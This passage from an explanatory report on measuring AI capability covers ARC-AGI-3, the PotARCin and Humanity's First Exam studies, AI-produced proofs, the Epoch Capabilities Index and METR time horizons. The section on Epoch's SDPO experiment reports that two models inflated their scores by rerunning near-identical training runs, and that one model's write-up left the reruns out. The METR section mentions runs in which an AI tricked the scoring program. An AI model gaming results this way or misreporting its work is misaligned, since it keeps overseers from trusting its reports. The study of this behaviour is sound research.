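The missing information matters because Astra's behaviour has two plausible explanations. Astra may be a general learner, which would probably write down the rules of an unfamiliar game and keep track of them. Or it may have picked up the habit by training on thousands of similar games, in which case its developers would deserve much of the credit.

### Training on the format

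The first section described evidence that Gemini 3 Deep Think had been trained on the grid puzzles. OpenAI and NVARC both did this openly, OpenAI by training o3 on public puzzles and NVARC by generating its own. This doesn't mean the models had seen the hidden puzzles, each of which had its own rule. But by 2026 the kind of puzzle was familiar, which makes it a "known unknown" in Chollet's terms. High scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are good evidence that a model can find new rules in a familiar setting, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in an unfamiliar one.

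The foundation took precautions with ARC-AGI-3. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. The official leaderboard is also meant for models without special preparation, but the foundation controls only the harness and the prompt, so it can't check whether a developer trained a model on large numbers of imitation games.

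The scores under 1% in March 2026 therefore come closest to showing how AI systems perform when they first meet the format. By September, developers had had access to it for more than a year, counting the preview. Training on imitation games would not reveal the rules of the private ones, but it could teach a model to test every control, look for a goal and write down what it finds. These habits are useful in any new environment, but it is unclear how far they extend beyond grid games.

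In *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation concluded that reasoning models were still limited by the knowledge they had acquired in training. ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to require almost no such knowledge, yet models nearly solved it within months. Either the foundation's conclusion was wrong, or developers had trained their models on this kind of game.

There is little evidence from other games. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game's format is very different from that of ARC-AGI-3, but it is a sequel to a popular game and explains its cards in words. A single win is also too little to estimate how often the model would succeed.

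Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will contain tasks that require new ideas, because the foundation believes current models are much better at applying known ideas than at inventing new ones.

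## Altered questions and unsolved research problems

A model that solves a hidden puzzle may be unable to use the rule it found for anything else, and the puzzle's designer already knew the answer. Some researchers therefore alter questions slightly and check whether models still succeed. Others give AI systems problems that nobody has solved or whose answers are unpublished.

### Reusing the rule of a puzzle

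Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models can reuse the rules they work out in grid puzzles. They took the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and added five tasks to each:

- Definition: write a program that turns any input grid into the correct output.
- Classification: decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule. All five decisions must be right.
- Constrained generation: invent a new pair of grids that follows the rule.
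- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule, while staying close to the original.
- Inversion: find an input grid that would produce a given output.

In the previous section's invented puzzle, the output contains only the largest grey shape, recolored blue. An inversion task would show that output, and any grid whose largest grey shape matched the blue one would be a correct answer.

The five models in the study produced the correct output grid, the usual task, for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. The models also ranked differently on the extra tasks. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the usual task, 63.4%, but passed all five extra tasks on 38.6% of puzzles. That was slightly more than the 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored about 88% on the usual task.

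The team also wrote 50 new puzzles, and no model passed all five tasks on these more than 8% of the time. Models had probably trained on the public puzzles, which would explain part of the drop in scores, but the new puzzles also seem harder. Nobody measured how well people do on the five tasks, so the low scores can't be compared with human ability. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning settings.

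Some of the drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passes each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes all five only 59% of the time. To distinguish a poor grasp of the rule from ordinary unreliability, Beger and colleagues chose 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tasks, and in 20.2% when given the same kind of task five times. Most of the failures on these puzzles would therefore have appeared through repetition alone, though the result might differ on puzzles that GPT-5.4 had failed.

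The paper's claim that models "frequently contradict" their own rules is weaker than it sounds. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the program matched the wrong answer only 21% of the time. A correct program can hardly match a wrong answer, so a low figure was almost inevitable. Each task also began in a fresh context, so the model couldn't see the program it had written. Still, a person who could write down a rule correctly probably wouldn't break it a few minutes later.

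### Easy questions, asked again and again

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied reliability directly in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote simple questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout.

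Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets 16 answers right in a row, four for each question in a family. If it answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. The family's score is the product of these figures for its four questions. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family. The question with the mistake gets 5/15, or a third, and the other three get 1, so the family also scores a third.

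| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 97% on one try and 86% on the stricter score. If their mistakes had been spread randomly across the questions, the stricter score would have been about 60%. It was higher because the mistakes clustered on certain questions, some of which a model got wrong every time.

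The description "easy for people" also needs qualifying. Four people tried one question from each family, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them answered correctly. Even after this selection, people got 90.8% right, which is lower than the best models' scores. The researchers didn't repeat questions or give people the altered versions, so it's unknown whether people are more consistent than the models.

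The test provides little evidence about how well models handle novelty. Models did about as well on the altered questions as on the originals, and about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects. The errors that most resemble a failure to notice novelty made up only 8% of wrong answers. In these, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle in which one condition had changed.

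More reasoning helped with some skills much more than others. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Fixing visual errors, such as miscounting mugs, mainly requires better visual perception.

Success fell much more on the altered terminal tasks in the first section, from 84% to 53%. Those changes made the old solution fail, whereas the same method still worked after Kelly and colleagues' changes. The size of the drop depends on what researchers alter, so a single figure for how well models handle "altered questions" would mean very little.

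### Proofs that nobody had written

Unsolved problems protect better against memorised answers, because they have no known answer to memorise. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson counted 372 major ones and, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002.

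A unique game is a puzzle with many variables and rules that link them in pairs, so that the value of either variable in a pair determines the value of the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by choosing a value for one variable, following the rules to get the rest, and trying another starting value if two rules clash. This method no longer works if, say, only 99% of the rules can hold at once, because following one bad rule may make all the later values wrong. The unique games conjecture is, roughly, that when the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish such a puzzle from one in which at most 1% of the rules can hold. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

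To prove this, a mathematician has to find a way to turn any instance of a known hard problem into a unique game of one of these two types. That construction is the hard part, and researchers had been looking for one since 2002. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson, found OpenAI's proof so unclear that it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". She complained that it mentions a lot of earlier work with too little explanation. But the proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so people don't need to follow the argument to find out whether it is correct.

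People were also making progress. Three researchers rushed out a related result when they heard rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had used a new kind of error-correcting code to prove a weaker statement about "4-to-1" games. Their paper suggests that the field was closer to an answer than 24 years without a proof would imply. The paper probably didn't help OpenAI's model, because Minzer had heard the rumours three days before he published.

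Another result is a faster multiplication algorithm, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The method children learn takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. By 2019 mathematicians had reduced this to about n × log n, and many believed that nothing could be faster. The new algorithm takes slightly fewer steps. Its parts may be old, but no earlier combination of them had reached this speed, and a model that only repeated expert opinion would have predicted that the search would fail.

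In November an AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The proof rules out a class of quantum speedups. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that most researchers already doubted such speedups would exist. The model could have guessed the conclusion from the literature, so anything new must be in the argument.

These results are strong evidence that AI systems can produce new ideas, but they don't show how well the systems cope with change. The rules of mathematics stay fixed while a model works on a proof, so mathematics is a closed world in the SAIL-ON researchers' sense. A list of solved problems also gives no success rate, because it leaves out the problems the model tried and failed to solve.

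### Rediscovering a training method

AI systems have done much worse when asked to invent methods in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch chose a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to have seen it in training. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and asked it to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline.

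Epoch then compared the improvement with SDPO's:

share of the gain = (new method's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for instance, a method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain. Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

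Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns.

A lack of new ideas can't fully explain these scores. Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of them matched the original result. Even carrying out a known idea was difficult, so the poor results of Sol and Fable 5 probably reflect weakness in both finding the idea and implementing it. The experiment covers only one invention, and other methods might be easier or harder to find.

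### Research that its own authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for, which is a kind of novelty detection. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate computing resources for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

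They gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents dropped these ideas when they failed in small, weak tests, and never found a better approach. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that none could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

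In the terminal tasks, some models similarly detected that a plan had failed but didn't change it. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, another copy of the model reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the flaws that human experts later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers who ran the study openly say they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because a second run of the table-data project, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, failed in much the same way, and the agents' own reviewers also found serious faults.

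### Do checkable answers explain the difference?

A common explanation for this contrast is that a computer can check a proof but can't check whether research is good. A system can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that pass. Developers can also reward correct answers during training, so a model gets far more practice at checkable work.

Some of the evidence fits. OpenAI released some of its results without Lean proofs and warned that some of these could have problems. Huxiu reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers and corrected 14 the day after the release because of a sign error. The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues likewise succeeded at engineering, where a crash shows that something is wrong, but failed at judging whether an experiment was worth running.

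But Epoch's experiment counts against the simple version of the explanation, because training methods receive a numerical score and the models still failed to invent a good one. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it had agents try to speed up a model's training. Its best agents made large gains, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, which suggests that a score can guide many small improvements without leading to a new idea.

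How good a check is probably matters more than whether there is one. Lean checks proofs exactly, and a system can use it to check one step of an argument before building on it. A training run takes hours and its score depends partly on luck, which is how Fable 5 and Sol made useless changes look good. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study could reject a paper but could not give the agents a better idea.

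The comparison has other weaknesses. OpenAI's model was unreleased and may have been better than the models in the two studies. OpenAI could also publish whichever problems its model had solved, while Epoch, Kirgis and their colleagues chose one or two questions in advance and reported what happened. A model given six days to work on two famous open problems picked in advance might well solve neither.

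The contrast remains with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks were everyday work rather than a search for new ideas, which suggests that judgement is a problem for models even when the work involves little novelty.

To test directly whether proof checking explains a model's success, researchers could give the model equally difficult problems with the same budget, but let it use a proof checker on only half of them. If it did equally well on both halves, checking during the work couldn't be the reason for its success, though checking during training still might be. To test the effect of training, researchers could repeat Kirgis and colleagues' study with models trained mainly on checkable tasks. If the original authors accepted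 the models' papers, that would be evidence that skill at proofs carries over to open-ended research.

The explanation would also be weaker if models improved equally fast at both kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) already reports some progress on tasks that are hard to score, but comparing the two rates would require a scale that covers both.

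## Whether any scale of AI capability can show a growth rate

Researchers would need a common scale to compare how fast AI is improving at proofs and at open-ended research, or to support the claim that AI capability as a whole grows exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no such scale exists. Exponential growth means growth by a constant ratio over equal periods, so measuring it requires a scale with equal units and a true zero. Some AI metrics have both, but in Lewis's view none of them measure capability itself.

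### From a score to an ability

Lewis separates two inferences that people usually make at once. The first is from a score to the skill tested, such as from the share of programming questions a model gets right to its skill at answering such questions. The second is from that skill to the ability people care about, such as being a good software engineer. Rough inferences are enough to rank models, because the model with the higher score is probably the better engineer, but measuring how much better it is requires both inferences to be nearly exact.

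Running speed is a proportional measure of sprinting ability. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. In football, faster players are better, other things being equal, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

The second link can also differ between uses, so the same gain in percentage points can be worth a great deal or almost nothing. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99% of the time is about as useless as one that does so 90% of the time, because only the last fraction of a percent makes it safe. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be enormously valuable even if it succeeded in 1% of its attempts.

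### Percentages, ratings and prediction error

A percentage score has a true zero, but it can't grow exponentially for long because it stops at 100%. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 was 0.5%. It could double seven times, to 64%, but an eighth doubling would take it past 100%. For the same reason, slower gains near the top don't show that AI progress is slowing.

How fast scores grow also depends on the scoring formula. Because ARC-AGI-3 squares its measure of action efficiency, halving the number of actions can quadruple a score instead of doubling it. A score of zero also doesn't mean a total lack of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

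Ratings based on contests have no ceiling. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength S, and

P(A beats B) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

If A is twice as strong as B, A wins two games out of three. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses, so strength is on a ratio scale. The Elo ratings used in chess are a logarithm of it:

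Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

Doubling a player's strength adds about 120 Elo points. If a player gains 120 points every year, their rating therefore rises linearly while their strength rises exponentially, even though both are based on the same games.

These ratios are real, but they are ratios of the odds of winning, which depend on how sharply the contest separates the players. In one of Lewis's examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. A very good recruiter would choose her almost every time, while a poor one would choose nearly at random. Measured by job offers, Alice would be far stronger than Bob with the first recruiter and about equal with the second, though her productivity and his would not have changed. Chess programs now never lose to people, but Lewis doubts that this makes them infinitely better at chess. Skill in chess does mostly mean winning, but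 most work doesn't involve beating an opponent.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text after its first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the trend for Anthropic's models, as OpenAI had already done for its own. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool. But it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Lewis compares such measures to human reaction time, which has a true zero but is only loosely related to intelligence, so someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever.

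### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's answer is to combine many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As old benchmarks become saturated, harder ones take over. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Its formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

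- The score is the share of the benchmark that the model should get right, from 0 to 1.
- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals it should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models of similar capability.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Statisticians call a curve used in this way a link function.

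Epoch knows only the scores, so it looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all of them. The first version, by Ho and colleagues, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch can place old and new benchmarks on the same scale because some models have been tested on both.

Suppose that Model A scores 88% on a benchmark and Model B scores 27%, and that α is 1. Solving the formula for C − D gives

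C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

This is ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 2 for Model A and ln(0.27 / 0.73) = −1 for Model B. Model A is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and Model B is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart.

The number 3 depends on using the logistic curve. The table shows the gap under other link functions. The unit is arbitrary, so the step from 27% to 50% equals 1 in every row.

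| Link function | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Gap between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Cumulative normal curve | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 − exp(−eˣ), which levels off abruptly at the top | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| exp(−e⁻ˣ), which levels off gradually at the top | 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The logistic curve and the straight line differ more near the extremes. Going from 95% to 98% counts for almost as much as going from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve, but about an eighth as much on the straight line.

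Lewis notes that the logistic curve and the cut-off straight line fitted the data about equally well when Ho and colleagues compared them (R² of 0.864 and 0.868), which gives little reason to prefer either. He considers this a minor problem because the choice mostly affects the gaps between individual models. The overall picture looks much the same even with each model's rank in place of its ECI.

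The index has no true zero either. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the original paper, but Epoch later changed the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score was 66% higher than GPT-4's on the old scale and is about 19% higher on the new one, so a doubling of the ECI would not mean that capability had doubled.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* does claim that the scale has equal units, so that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. But in the original paper, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, whereas many people had found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that this might be because data on early models are sparse or because there were many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Lewis suggests that the units simply come from the modelling assumptions. People's impressions are a poor measure,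 but without them it is unclear what would make two 10-point gains equal.

One reader of Lewis's essay objected that steady growth on such a scale is just exponential growth in other units, as with Elo ratings. This is partly right. Rearranging the formula gives

odds of a correct answer = score / (1 − score) = e^(α(C − D))

Each ECI point therefore multiplies the odds by e^α, but α varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The odds double with every 3.3 points on ARC-AGI and every 8.7 points on WeirdML. If the index rises by 15 points a year, they double in under three months on ARC-AGI and in about seven months on WeirdML, so growth is exponential on both benchmarks but has no single rate.

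Researchers could in principle select benchmarks with equal slopes and get a single growth rate. As Lewis points out, this would still be the growth rate of the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly.

### Faster growth from 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 record-setting models. The 90% confidence interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the change could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024.

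Ho and colleagues had already found that AI capability improved nearly twice as fast from April 2024, at 0.689 of their original units a year, up from 0.352. But when they tried their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve by how well they predicted later results. Two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

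The index has kept rising quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That is 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder a year earlier, although Epoch has since changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

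### Faster models or different tests

Lewis proposes another explanation for the acceleration. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and Epoch prefers benchmarks that are not yet saturated, so the tests in the index change along with the models. Around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the subjects in which reasoning models are strongest.

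As a simplified example of how this could change a trend, suppose that models steadily gain 10 points a year in general knowledge and 20 in reasoning. If knowledge makes up 80% of an index and reasoning 20%, the index rises by 12 points a year. If new tests reverse those shares, it rises by 18. Progress then seems to have sped up by half, although neither skill is improving faster than before.

Lewis also found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that Epoch used to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. A model needs less extra capability to raise its score on a steep benchmark, so a set of steeper benchmarks could make steady progress look faster.

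The ECI formula is supposed to correct for this, but the correction only works if the slopes are right. A rise in score from 20% to 80% corresponds to about 13 ECI points with a slope of 0.21, but about 35 with a slope of 0.08. Slopes are especially hard to estimate for a new benchmark on which few models have done well. The correction also assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched.

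Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive". Newer benchmarks may really be sharper, and the formula may correctly account for this. Older ones may also look shallow only because most of the models tested on them score near the maximum.

Epoch's 2026 study checked the ECI against three other measures. One was the time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Growth in time horizons also sped up, as did growth in an index made only from mathematics tests. The third measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

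The measures that agree are not fully independent. Lewis points out that only one benchmark in the mathematics index dates from before 2024, and that its slope is 30% to 40% lower than the others'. He makes a similar argument about time horizons, which the next section covers. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so a changing mix of tests can't have affected it, and its steady trend fits his explanation. *WeirdML time horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, also reports no bend in 2024, though language models estimated how long the tasks would take a person.

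Epoch AI has a different explanation for WeirdML. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that companies have not focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

Both explanations may be partly right. Companies trained reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming, so faster progress in those subjects is plausible. Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures mostly cover those two subjects, and that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The near-doubling is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI as a whole accelerated. Researchers could get a better estimate by running models from before and after 2024 on the same broad set of tasks. If the acceleration still appeared, changes in the tests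 could not be the cause.

Less obvious choices also affect the index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which inflates the scores.

### What comparisons remain possible

Lewis accepts that models can still be ranked if his argument is right. If one model beats another on most benchmarks, it is probably more capable, whatever units are used. Rankings can therefore show that AI is improving, and they are often enough for choosing a model. They are less reliable when models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general score predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

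Rankings can't show a rate of progress, because the number of places gained depends on how often companies release models. If a company splits one large improvement into 100 small releases, the record moves up 100 places instead of one.

Rankings and release dates allow some comparisons of speed. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142 on the ECI. The first open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to score higher was a version of Qwen3, released about seven months later. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order leaves this delay unchanged. Researchers can therefore measure whether such delays are growing or shrinking without deciding what an ECI point means, but they can't turn the delays into a growth rate for capability.

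Epoch defends a stronger claim, that relative changes in the slope of the ECI trend show faster or slower progress. Anthropic uses its own version of the index in this way. A company statement quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two* puts its trend at about 13.6 points a year through Claude Opus 4.6, and the next model, Opus 4.7, about one point above the line. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had continued the trend. (A later section covers METR's use of the ECI in assessing AI research at Anthropic.)

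This works best over short periods, since even a badly curved scale is almost straight over a small part of its range. Over many years, rescaling can turn steady growth into gradual acceleration. A smooth rescaling can't put a sharp break in a smooth trend, so a sharp break in 2024 would be better evidence of a real change. But Epoch can only narrow the date of the break to a 17-month period, and several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well. New tests could also produce a sharp break.

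Another reader of Lewis's essay replied that even temperature has no obviously correct scale, and that a measure only needs to predict useful outcomes. Lewis agrees that early thermometers had similar problems. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and scientists took a long time to develop a scale that didn't depend on the liquid. But those thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas one measure of AI progress rises in a straight line and another exponentially. Ho and colleagues did find that the ECI explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. That makes the ECI useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show which of the two scales is closer to capability.

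### Money and labor as units

Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option. Money has a true zero and equal units, so a claim that revenue has doubled has a clear meaning. Revenue is also closer than a benchmark score to what most people care about. If customers will pay twice as much for a new model, it is worth twice as much to them, whether or not it is twice as capable.

But revenue also depends on competition, subsidies and how quickly customers adopt a product. If several companies begin to sell equally good models, prices may collapse while the models stay the same. Rapid revenue growth also can't continue for long. Someone replying to Lewis observed that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing on its current trend, it would match the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

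Measuring the cost of a fixed level of performance avoids some of these problems. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this cost is falling faster for AI than it has for any other transformative technology. Researchers only need to find the cheapest model that reaches a given score at each date, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. The result can show a true exponential decline, but only in the price of an existing ability. The best models could stop improving while that price continued to fall.

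Labor saved is closer to capability than price is. If a task takes a worker 10 hours without AI and 5 hours with it, AI saves 5 hours, which can be measured on a ratio scale. But the saving also depends on the worker, the task and how well people use the tool. Lewis notes that METR's measured time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while its studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain, with many caveats. The length of the tasks AI can complete is therefore a poor guide to how much labor it saves.

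## Time horizons: measuring AI by the length of human tasks

METR's time horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it, and an AI's horizon is the length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's chart of these horizons has become the best-known evidence that AI progress is exponential, and most of the dispute about it concerns what a doubling of the horizon shows about the AI.

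### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours.

METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used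 an expert's figure instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Next, the AI attempts each task six times, with a limit on how long it can run. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here, t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the logistic curve from the previous section. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

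Suppose an AI succeeds in 80% of its runs on 1-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of 16 as the tasks get 16 times longer, so each doubling in length halves the odds, and β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The odds reach 1 to 1 after two doublings, at 4 hours, which is the AI's horizon.

| Task length | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
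|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour. Real data never fit this neatly. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that twenty versions of one exercise don't dominate the result.

### What a horizon means

A 4-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work by itself. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. An AI also can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks. A thousand separate 1-hour mathematics problems count as 1-hour tasks, not as one 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

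Even when an AI succeeds on about 50% of tasks of a given length, it often gets the same result each time it repeats a task. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. An AI got the same result in all its runs at a task 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every run were an independent draw from METR's curve. So human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular AI, and running the same task again adds little information.

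### The record from 2025 to 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had horizons of about an hour, and the record had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR had compared three shapes of growth. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. METR did not use an S-shaped curve because it saw no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. (The next section covers S-shaped fits.)

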